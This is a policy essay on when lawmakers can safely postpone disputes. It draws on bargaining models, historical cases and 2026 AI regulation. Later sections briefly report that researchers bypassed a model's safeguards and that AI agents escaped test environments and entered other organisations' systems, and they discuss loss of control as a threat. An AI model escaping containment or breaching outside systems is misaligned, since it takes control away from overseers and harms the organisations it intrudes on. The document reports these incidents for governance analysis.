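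The drafters of Australia's constitution left the rules for federal elections to parliament in 1901, but provided that each state's existing election laws would apply until parliament acted. Ginsburg and Dixon report that the law on who could vote took one year and the law on election procedures took seventeen, and that these delays had no practical consequences. The seventeen years are counted to an act of 1918, but parliament had already passed an electoral act in 1902, so the gap was much shorter. The state laws would have covered a long gap equally well.

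State laws were still a poor default for some people. At the first federal election, in 1901, women could vote in South Australia and Western Australia but not in the other four states. The next year parliament gave most women the vote and denied it to most Aboriginal people. The default kept elections running but didn't make them fair. Ginsburg and Dixon recommend defaults mainly for that continuity, particularly when the stakes are high.

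### Why each side waits for the other

One drawback of a tolerable interim rule is that nobody is in a hurry to replace it. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, study this problem in countries with ruinous inflation. Everyone may agree that the government must close its deficit, but it takes years to do so because each group hopes another will pay most of the new taxes. Alesina and Drazen treat this as a war of attrition, a model that biologists devised for two animals fighting over a prize. The fight wears both animals down for as long as it lasts, and the first to leave loses.

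In their model, inflation or other damaging taxes hurt two groups until one concedes. Each group knows how much the wait hurts it but not how much it hurts the other. The group that concedes pays a share α of the new taxes, which is more than half, and the other pays 1 − α. If the total bill is B, the gain from letting the other side concede first is

G = (2α − 1)B.

A group holds out for another month as long as hG > c, where h is the chance that the other side concedes that month, G is what the group gains from that concession, and c is what it loses by waiting. As months pass without a concession, each group infers that its opponent is fairly tough, and h eventually falls far enough that one of them gives in.

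Suppose the bill is 100 and the loser pays 80 percent of it. The winner then pays 20, so G is 60. If waiting costs 3 a month, a group holds out as long as it thinks the other has more than a 5 percent chance of conceding that month. Cutting the cost of waiting to 1 lowers that threshold to about 1.7 percent. If waiting still costs 3 but the loser pays only 60 percent of the bill, G is 20 and the threshold is 15 percent. With an even split, neither group gains by waiting, so both settle at once.

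Alesina and Drazen prove general versions of these results. The expected delay is longer when the burden is more unequal and shorter when waiting is more painful. Wages that rise automatically with prices can prolong inflation because they protect people from it.

In the historical examples, the terms finally adopted had often been proposed before. Prime Minister Raymond Poincaré's 1926 plan, which stabilised the French currency, closely resembled his failed plan of 1924. Israel's successful programme of July 1985 contained many measures that the government had previously rejected. While they waited, the groups learned mainly how long the others could hold out. That kind of learning has no option value, since it doesn't help anyone choose a better rule.

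The examples also fit another explanation. In France and Italy, the right had gained power by the time the government acted, and workers then bore most of the burden. The settlements may owe as much to that shift in power as to exhaustion. Alesina and Drazen chose the episodes to motivate their model and did not test it on a full sample.

Like Zartman's theory of ripeness, the model implies that an interim rule will speed up a settlement only if it hurts the people who can concede. In Australia, the delay hurt hardly anyone who could have ended it, but it also did little damage.

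### What a deadline changes

Suppose the two groups in the example will each lose 50 if they have not agreed by the end of the year. In December a group that holds out pays 3, gains 60 if the other concedes, and loses 50 if it doesn't. Holding out is now worthwhile only if the chance p of a concession satisfies

60p − 50(1 − p) − 3 > 0,

which requires p to exceed about 48 percent, compared with 5 percent in an ordinary month. If the group thinks an extension is as likely as the penalty, and that it could still concede afterwards, the figure falls to 33 percent. A deadline that people expect to move therefore loses a good deal of its force.

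By the same arithmetic, both groups have little reason to concede in October. Damiano, Li and Suen (2012) show in *Optimal deadlines for agreements* that a deadline can cause stalling, in which negotiators stop making concessions until near the end, or deadlock, in which they stop for good. Extending the deadline does harm when talks have stalled but helps when they are deadlocked. A legislature asked for more time would therefore need to know which has happened, and the negotiators have good reason to be vague about that. Damiano and colleagues also find that some delay can be useful despite the losses it causes, since it may lead negotiators to share information and so make a better decision.

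Short deadlines make negotiations more likely to fail. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, an experiment by Karagözoğlu and Kocher, people bargained under different time limits. Their opening proposals and concessions were much the same under each limit, but with less time they more often failed to agree, especially when their first proposals had been far apart. The experiment covers private bargains between individuals, whereas legislators answer to voters and can usually change the deadline themselves.

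The US Congress tried a deadline with a severe penalty in 2011. It gave a committee of twelve members until November 23 to find $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If they failed, automatic cuts would hit both defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and domestic programmes, which Democrats wanted to protect. The committee failed anyway, evidently because both parties found the cuts easier to accept than a compromise. Congress delayed the cuts by two months, let them begin in March 2013 and later softened them several times.

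A more successful design treats inaction as consent. Members of Congress could see that the country had too many military bases, but none wanted to lose one at home. From 1988 an independent commission drew up lists of bases to close, and each took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list, so members never had to vote for closing a local base. Congress let all five lists stand, the last in 2005.

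### Courts that delay their own rulings

Judges have little power to enforce their rulings, so they sometimes postpone the effect of one that a government might defy. Dixon and Issacharoff (2016) describe several ways of doing this in *Living to Fight Another Day*. A court may declare a law invalid but suspend the declaration, apply a new principle only to future cases, or let the government comply in stages. It may also decide a case narrowly while announcing a broad principle for later use. They find such strategies in some of the most successful systems of constitutional review, including those of Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia.

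The delay may serve a purely practical purpose. In 1985 Canada's supreme court held that almost every law Manitoba had passed since 1890 was invalid, because the province had enacted them only in English. Striking them down immediately would have left Manitoba with hardly any law. The court kept the old statutes in force while officials translated them, and set deadlines of the end of 1988 for current laws and the end of 1990 for the others. The province then re-enacted its laws in both languages.

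Other delays protect the court, because young courts in countries emerging from authoritarian rule may need years to gain enough support to restrain a president. Lawyers can provide some of that support. Dixon and Issacharoff recount that when Pakistan's President Pervez Musharraf tried to remove the chief justice in 2007, lawyers demonstrated in the streets and helped get the judge reinstated. Without such support, a court may gain nothing by waiting, and Dixon and Issacharoff warn that deferral sometimes only postpones an unavoidable conflict.

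School segregation in the United States is the best-known example of a court delay that went badly. In 1954 the Supreme Court held that separate schools for Black and white children were unconstitutional. A year later it left enforcement to local federal judges, telling them to act "with all deliberate speed" but setting no deadline. Most southern members of Congress signed a manifesto against the ruling in 1956, and in the 1963–64 school year only about 1 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children.

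This changed after a 1964 law let federal officials withhold money from segregated districts and the Supreme Court stopped tolerating delay later in the decade. By 1972–73, about nine in ten Black children in those states attended school with at least some white children. An immediate order in 1955 might have met even fiercer defiance, since President Eisenhower had to send soldiers to Little Rock in 1957 to protect nine students. But the long delay did little harm to segregationist officials, and Black families had no way to end it.

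### Oslo and Brčko

In the Oslo accords of 1993 and 1995, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization recognised each other and set up limited Palestinian self-rule in parts of the West Bank and Gaza. They left Jerusalem, refugees, Israeli settlements, security and borders to later talks, which were to begin by May 1996. A permanent arrangement was to replace the interim one by May 4, 1999.

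The two parties made the decisions themselves, so either could block a settlement, and nothing would happen automatically if they missed the deadline. The second accord barred steps that would change the status of the territories before the final talks, but Israel did not accept that this applied to settlement building. The West Bank's settler population, excluding East Jerusalem, grew from about 110,000 in 1993 to about 190,000 in 2000. The Antarctic negotiators had made such gains legally worthless, but houses in the West Bank were useful to their residents whatever their legal status.

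Opponents of the accords also used the time to mount attacks. An Israeli settler killed 29 worshippers in Hebron in 1994, Hamas bombed Israeli buses, and in November 1995 an Israeli extremist assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. The final talks opened on time but made no progress for years. The parties missed the 1999 deadline, set another for September 2000, and failed to agree at Camp David that July. An uprising began in late September, and by 2005 the violence had killed more than 3,000 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis. Much of the interim division of the West Bank, intended to last five years, remained in place for decades.

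Defenders of Oslo may be right that no agreement on Jerusalem was available in 1993, so the alternative was no agreement at all. But an interim period is a poor way to reach the harder agreement if the parties can build on disputed land and their opponents can attack while it lasts.

Bosnia's peace negotiators also postponed an equally bitter dispute in 1995, but they arranged the delay very differently. Talks at Dayton, Ohio, almost collapsed over the town of Brčko, which lies on a narrow corridor linking the two halves of Bosnia's Serb territory. The negotiators gave an arbitration tribunal a year to decide. The tribunal missed that deadline by more than two years, but an international supervisor governed the transition from 1997, and nobody could veto the ruling. In March 1999 the tribunal made Brčko a self-governing district that belonged to both sides, and it has remained peaceful.

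NATO troops were in Bosnia throughout, and this probably mattered as much as the tribunal. *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (Kane, 2019) reviews statistical work on guarantees by outsiders, beginning with Barbara Walter's study of 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Walter found that negotiated settlements succeeded more often when an outside power guaranteed them, especially when that power sent more troops. Because outsiders may prefer easy cases, she also looked closely at 17 wars in which the parties negotiated. She found that whether they carried out their agreements depended directly on when foreign troops arrived and left.

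Arbitration, the remedy used in Brčko, may not have been possible for Jerusalem, because Israelis and Palestinians would hardly have accepted it. Parties rarely let someone else decide a dispute when they could not accept losing. At Dayton they did so because the rest of the peace agreement was complete and they would otherwise have lost it.

### Does it help to settle some issues first?

Mediators often follow the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. IFIT's *Partial Agreements* (2023) argues that this rule can be counterproductive, because conditions seldom favour a comprehensive deal and several limited deals may sometimes be wiser. A partial agreement settles some issues and defers the rest.

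Madhav Joshi, Matthew Hauenstein and Jason Quinn studied 42 comprehensive peace agreements and 236 partial ones, covering 51 kinds of provision. Parties that had signed more partial agreements went on to carry out more of the comprehensive one, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Partial peace deals may facilitate comprehensive accords, offering roadmap for policymakers, practitioners*. Pursuing more partial agreements was generally the better strategy even if it lengthened the talks, but long negotiations without any were never better than short ones. The length of a delay therefore mattered less than whether the parties settled anything during it.

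The finding may partly reflect existing trust, since parties who already trust one another probably sign more partial agreements and also keep their word more often. It also covers only how much of a comprehensive agreement the parties carried out, so it leaves out talks that never produced one, such as Oslo's. In Colombia, governments and armed groups had signed 36 partial agreements since the 1980s, yet Joshi and Sánchez-Ramírez (2022), in *The Limited Impact of Partial Peace Agreements*, judge that these were not enough to end the fighting, though they could build trust for further talks.

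Even signed peace agreements often fail. One study that Kane cites found that only 58 percent of 216 agreements signed between 1975 and 2011 ended the violence for at least five years. To find out what helps after a breakdown, Kartsonaki, Fontana and Wolff read 147 agreements from ten peace processes, each of which had relapsed into violence at least once. They identified three ways of keeping former enemies talking: regular forums, scheduled reviews of how each side is carrying out the agreement, and set procedures for resolving disputes. *Mechanisms for Dialogue*, a summary from IFSH, the Hamburg institute where Kartsonaki works, adds that these provisions are also meant to make the parties accountable to one another and to the mediators.

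Every process in the sample had relapsed, so the study can't show that such provisions prevent a relapse. More modestly, they plausibly let the parties know in advance where to meet and whom to ask for a ruling when a deadline passes or a ceasefire breaks down. In later work using large datasets and fourteen peace processes, Kartsonaki, Fontana and their colleagues found that the choice of mediator also matters. The University of Birmingham's *How to Prevent Civil War Recurrence* reports that United Nations leadership, together with provisions to include women in post-war society, reduced the probability of a new war by 37 percent.

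### The EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start of strict duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, lending, education and policing. Companies that sell such systems must manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and make human oversight possible. For AI in products that already had safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the duties were to begin a year later.

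Legislators postponed both dates through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for the first group, a delay of sixteen months, and August 2, 2028 for the second, a delay of twelve. The dates for the separate duties of companies that build general-purpose models did not change.

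The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and many national governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. Starting on time would have meant asking companies to meet requirements that nobody had spelled out, before some countries had inspectors to check compliance. In these circumstances, a delay can reduce both error and adaptation costs.

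More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the package, which they saw as a retreat from fundamental rights. In January 2026 Europe's data protection authorities warned that the delay could weaken protection in a fast-changing field, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The delay also gave more time to the standards bodies, the Commission and the governments, which had all missed deadlines, while companies that had prepared on time lost whatever advantage they expected from doing so.

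Another objection to postponement is that products sold during the wait may never have to comply. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt from them unless its maker later changes the design significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet the new standards. The postponement gives developers sixteen more months to release such products and a reason to launch before the deadline.

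Other laws apply in the meantime. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned some practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, equality law forbids discrimination in hiring, and medical devices must still pass safety checks. A rejected applicant can sue an employer whose software discriminates, but proving the discrimination will be harder without the records and tests that the postponed duties would require.

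The new dates are firmer than the Commission first proposed. It had wanted the duties to begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. That could have brought the duties into force earlier, but it would have given anyone who preferred a delay a reason to slow down the standards. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready.

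Companies may doubt this, since legislators have already moved the date once. They also postponed the EU's law against importing goods linked to deforestation from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, and then by another year. If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can write its own technical specifications. If it begins preparing them in 2027, companies will have less reason to expect another extension. For now, the interim period suits the companies and the officials who are behind schedule, and the people the systems assess have little power to hurry either group.

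The table compares the main cases. Its ratings of the stakes are rough judgments, and several differences besides design affected the outcomes. For example, Bosnia had foreign troops, and few people wanted to obstruct Australia's election laws.

| Case | Stakes | Rule in the meantime | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, oil revenue, 2005 | High | Vague constitutional clauses | None | A regional law, later struck down |
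| Iraq, constitutional review, 2005 | High | The existing text | Four months | Proposals stalled in parliament |
| Afghanistan, political parties, 1964 | High | No legal parties | None | No law before the coup of 1973 |
| Brazil, interest-rate cap, 1988 | Moderate | No cap | None | Congress deleted the clause in 2003 |
| Australia, federal elections, 1901 | Moderate | State election laws | None | Federal laws from 1902 |
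| Manitoba, language of laws, 1985 | High | Old laws stayed in force | 1988 and 1990 | Laws re-enacted in both languages |
| American schools, 1955 | High | Segregation | No date | Almost no change for nine years |
| Taiwan, same-sex marriage, 2017 | High | No same-sex marriage | Two years, then automatic registration | Law passed a week early |
| Oslo, final status, 1993 | Very high | Limited Palestinian self-rule | May 1999 | No agreement, then an uprising |
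| Brčko, 1995 | High | Serb control, supervised from 1997 | December 1996 | Binding ruling in 1999 |
| EU, high-risk AI, 2026 | Moderate to high | Bans and other existing laws | December 2027 and August 2028 | Still open |

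## Rules written during a crisis

Legislators who postpone a dispute without setting a date may end up settling it after a disaster. Some writers on AI think binding international rules are unlikely to come about otherwise. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, argue that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and that better-designed summits will not change this. They think a crisis might, because it makes inaction worse than agreement and leaves opponents less time to block a rule. They don't want a crisis, and they call their approach second-best.

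They also accept that many crises produce no lasting rules. They think governments are most likely to agree on such rules when a disaster hurts all the major powers alike, its cause is clear, suitable institutions already exist, and somebody has the authority to act quickly.

### Chernobyl, Basel III and WannaCry

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. Five months later, governments adopted two treaties in Vienna. One requires a country to warn others of an accident whose radiation could reach them, and the other sets out how countries request and give help. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, gave them a place to negotiate and had already published nonbinding guidelines on both subjects. But neither treaty set safety standards for reactors. Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing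 one another's reports and sets no penalties.

The financial crisis took longer to produce an agreement. The American bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published the standards known as Basel III in December 2010. These raised the shareholders' capital that a bank should hold from 2 to 7 percent of its risk-weighted assets, with a transition until 2019. The committee has no legal power, so the standards became binding only as each country wrote them into its own law. Wilkinson and colleagues credit existing institutions for the reforms, but note that poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little influence over them. The committee itself was created in response to an earlier crisis, the bank failures of 1974.

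In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that locked users' files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The National Cyber Security Centre, then seven months old, helped coordinate the British response, and the government later centralised its handling of such attacks. No binding international rule followed. Wilkinson and colleagues think the attack helped clarify that hospitals are off limits, but in 2015 a United Nations group had already proposed voluntary norms against attacking critical infrastructure.

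COVID-19 has been cited as a warning against leaving rules until a crisis. It killed more than 7 million people by the official count, yet governments didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and much of the agreement's guidance is nonbinding or missing. These problems have been blamed on a weak World Health Organization, disputes over the origin of the virus and distrust of experts.

These cases do not show that binding rules come only after a disaster. The EU and California passed their AI laws without one. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, using an amendment that American officials had drafted years earlier. Wilkinson and colleagues cite that agreement to show the value of a ready draft, but governments reached it without a disaster. Crises are also so common that almost any treaty will have followed one. Wilkinson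 and colleagues' argument is more convincing for limits on the most advanced AI, which would need the consent of the two countries with the most to lose.

### What a crisis does to the cost of a settlement

A disaster can break a deadlock quickly. From the mid-1970s Congress repeatedly failed to pass a general law on liability for oil spills, partly because members disagreed about whether it should override stricter state laws. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and by August 1990 both chambers had passed a law with no votes against it. The law let states keep their power to impose stricter liability, so a crisis would not necessarily help supporters of federal preemption for AI.

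Haste also favours people who already have a proposal ready. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with surveillance powers that the Justice Department had earlier sought without success. Some of these powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of those permanent in 2006. People outside government and industry can benefit too. In 2007 the law professor Elizabeth Warren proposed an agency to protect borrowers, and Congress created one in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

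Dodd-Frank also shows that legislators can defer disputes during a crisis. It left almost 400 rules for agencies to write, and five years later more than a third were still unfinished. By then banks had recovered and were lobbying over the details.

In the earlier worked example, acting in calm conditions cost 50: 10 for reaching agreement and 40 in expected mistakes. If a crisis cuts the cost of agreement to 4 but lowers the chance of choosing the right rule from 60 to 50 percent, expected mistakes rise to 50 and the total is 54, slightly more than before. If a carefully prepared draft keeps the chance at 60 percent, the total falls to 44. These totals exclude damage from the disaster itself, which would outweigh the saving if it exceeded 6.

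A crisis can also improve the rule by showing what actually went wrong. But politicians may give too much weight to one event and regulate that failure while neglecting more likely ones.

### Did American nuclear regulators overreact?

Nuclear power is the usual example of overreaction, and Winter and Bullock use it to argue for patience. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and researchers have found no clear effect on health. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for nearly a year and then required changes to equipment, training and emergency plans at every plant. Companies with half-built reactors had to redesign and rebuild parts of them.

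Stricter inspections after the Three Mile Island accident led the Tennessee Valley Authority to shut down two large nuclear plants in 1985. The economist Edson Severnini found that coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity, air pollution rose around them, and babies born in the most affected places weighed less. His study is good evidence that closing a reactor can harm people, but it does not estimate how likely those reactors were to have an accident.

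The Three Mile Island accident does not explain most of the industry's decline, though. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, largely because electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that construction costs rose by about 23 percent a year for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Regulation may have caused some of that rise, but it was regulation written before the accident. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. Some of this supervision existed to satisfy regulators, so the study does not fully separate these factors from regulation.

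The new rules also addressed real faults. A presidential commission blamed poor operator training and a confusing control room, among other things. American reactors ran at about 56 percent of their capacity in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. Regulation doesn't account for all of the improvement, since the industry set up its own inspection body in 1979 and later changes in ownership also helped.

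Much of the avoidable expense seems to have come from imposing the rules on plants already under construction. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made much the same mistake that operators at Three Mile Island made eighteen months later. Davis-Besse was running at low power and escaped serious damage. Better training after that near miss would have cost little. An engineer warned colleagues about the mistake, but nobody passed the warning on to other plants in time.

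### Export controls as an emergency AI law

The United States improvised its first emergency restriction on a frontier model in June 2026. Trump had postponed an executive order on voluntary testing before signing a weaker version on June 2. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that lobbying reportedly cut the proposed testing period from 90 days to 30.

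On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using either model. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply, and no previous export control had restricted foreign access to a frontier AI model. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it suspended both models for everyone.

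The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company later reported, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that less capable models could find the same flaws and that government testers agreed Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. If Anthropic is right, the order did little for security, though the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

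The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments, including looking for security risks and telling the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed.

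Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, the first such request to an American developer before a launch. OpenAI first released the model to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company confirmed that it had limited the release at the government's request, but said this should not become the long-term default. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI might not have felt free to refuse after seeing Anthropic lose its newest products in 90 minutes shortly before.

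The emergency action also changed what some companies wanted. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing Politico, reported that AI executives who had supported deregulation were now asking for a formal framework. Unpredictable intervention may therefore make a statute easier to pass, even if the intervention is a mistake.

### Europe's slower response

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. Both companies told the European Commission before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers took effect days later, and Fortune (2026) reported that its AI Office was adding 38 people.

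The Commission requested information in October and sent more specific questions in early November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

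Europe had a statute but still had to argue about whether it covered the incidents, because of the gap for unreleased models that Huijts describes. OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was chiefly responsible for one of the breaches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The article also notes that an agent can behave in ways nobody intended without causing the kind of harm that clearly triggers a report. European legislators had settled who could investigate but left unclear what a developer must do about a dangerous model it never sells.

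### Regulation by presidential action

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) describes how American presidents increasingly regulate the economy through emergency, foreign affairs and national security powers, without a new law from Congress. It criticises the practice as less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rulemaking. Passing a law requires compromise among representatives, and an agency usually has to hear from the people a rule affects, but a president "decides which outside interest groups to consult" (quoted in Jotwell).

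Their article predates the June order, which Ramzanali and Lenhart treat as an example. The order fits the article imperfectly, because the Commerce Department issued it under existing export law and the article is mainly about presidents using their own powers. But Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual procedures too, so much of the article's criticism applies. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the order was opaque and that almost nobody had foreseen it. The order also disrupted people who had no part in the dispute. HSF Kramer describes a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, and Chatham House reports that the EU lost its access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it.

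The case for such action is that it takes hours, while ordinary rulemaking often takes more than a year. Meyer and Sitaraman acknowledge that it involves fewer procedures and less review by courts, which is what an official would want if a model were helping attackers break into hospitals. A wrong order is also easy to lift. Anthropic had its models back in less than three weeks, while a mistaken statute might have lasted for years.

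The need for speed justifies an emergency power only while the emergency lasts. A statute could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give a court their reasons within a few days. The suspension would then lapse unless the court approved it. This would keep most of the speed and remove much of the secrecy. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process, though any developer would prefer a process that is harder to use against it.

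### Disasters that leave no second chance

Waiting for a crisis to force the decision makes sense only if people can write better rules afterwards. Banks and hospitals recovered, and governments could learn from the damage. If an AI system permanently escaped control, or someone used one to start an uncontrollable epidemic, there might be no functioning government left to learn from it. Wilkinson and colleagues list loss of control among the crises that could open the way to agreement, but only a loss of control mild enough to recover from could do so.

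In the worked example, waiting for a crisis can never save more than 50, the expected cost of acting now. If an unrecoverable disaster counts as a loss of 10,000, an early rule that lowered its probability by more than half a percentage point would be worth its full cost. The figures are invented, and a large enough loss can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. Supporters of a rule still have to show that it would lower the risk, since a bad rule might let a more careless developer take the lead.

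Less extreme harm, such as the theft of a dangerous model, can also be permanent.

Small accidents may warn of larger ones, as the one at Davis-Besse could have. The escaped agents of 2026 were such a warning, and by early December they had led to investigations and proposals but no federal statute. A warning helps only if someone is required to report it, someone else is required to study it, and an authority can act on the findings. The first serious accident might also be unlike any earlier one.

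### Preparing before the emergency

Part of preparing for an emergency is agreeing on what counts as one. In June, companies and officials had no common measure of how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. If a measure like this had existed in June, the two sides could have argued about the evidence without also arguing about the standard. But the companies are writing the first draft, and a government without its own draft may adopt theirs.

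Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing treaties in separate parts, so that governments can adopt the ones that suit a particular crisis. They also recommend defining in advance what triggers emergency powers, giving public AI safety institutes a formal role in the response, and setting up direct lines between governments like the one the United States and the Soviet Union created after the Cuban missile crisis. Officials would rehearse all of this. Most of these steps require money and practice more than agreement on the hardest disputes, and they would be useful in many emergencies.

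Countries with little influence need to take part in the drafting. If they wait, they may end up bound by rules that others wrote, as many poorer countries did after 2008. Chatham House points out that the American order of June made joint preparation harder because it also cut off foreign AI safety institutes that could have helped study the models.

A draft treaty can also look more complete than it is. Wilkinson and colleagues would let governments start drafting but postpone decisions about enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until the approval stage. This would make the treaty easier to draft, but if it were meant to stop a dangerous training run, governments would still have to decide during the emergency who could order the halt and what would happen to a country that refused.

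## Which disputes over frontier AI can wait

Congress is unlikely to settle every dispute over frontier AI before the next emergency, so it has to choose which to take up first. Five questions can guide the choice. Will legislators learn much by waiting? Will investment in frontier AI, or dependence on it, grow in the meantime? Will one side gain power? Is there a workable interim default? Can legislators undo the rule if it turns out to be wrong?

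The answers help estimate the quantities in the earlier worked example: q (learning), D1 (the later cost of deciding), H (harm during the wait) and K (the cost of correcting a mistake). One answer can outweigh the other four, so counting them is not enough. For example, if the interim default risks a permanent disaster, it hardly matters that officials are learning a lot.

The judgments in the table are rough, and a reader who fears disaster less, or distrusts officials more, could reasonably change several of them.

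| Dispute | Would waiting teach much? | Will investment or dependence grow? | Will one side gain power? | Workable default? | Can a wrong rule be undone? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Little | Little | Little | In part, under state and EU law | Easily | Settle now |
| Outside testing | Yes, but mainly through testing | Little | Somewhat | Voluntary tests | Fairly easily | Require access now, set pass marks later |
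| Power to block | Little about who should decide | A lot | Unclear | Poor | Orders yes, the power less so | Settle the procedure now |
| Automated AI research | A lot | A lot | Probably the leading developer | Poor | Yes, but not a lost lead | Require measurement and a short limit now |
| Preemption | A lot | Somewhat | Unclear | Good | With difficulty | Wait |
| International verification | Somewhat | Somewhat | Possibly | Weak | Not if secrets leak | Build the tools now, leave the treaty |

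### The pace of AI and the pace of law

Which disputes can wait depends partly on how much AI changes while a bill becomes law. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents therefore succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March.

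Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the overall rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind September's GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent.

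Google DeepMind was more cautious in its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research, based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75 percent of its production code, but people still had to edit about 88 percent of changes. An internal index built from 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

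Google's newer rate is 1.3 times its older one, and a few months of data may be too little to confirm a change of that size. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied Anthropic in depth and estimated in November that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Google's figure is at the bottom of that range, so the findings conflict less than they appear to, though the two studies measured different things. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, was attributing the lab's faster progress to AI's help in building new models.

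Recent AI laws took between one and more than five years to get from proposal to enforcement, when they got there at all.

| Law | Proposed | Enforceable | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
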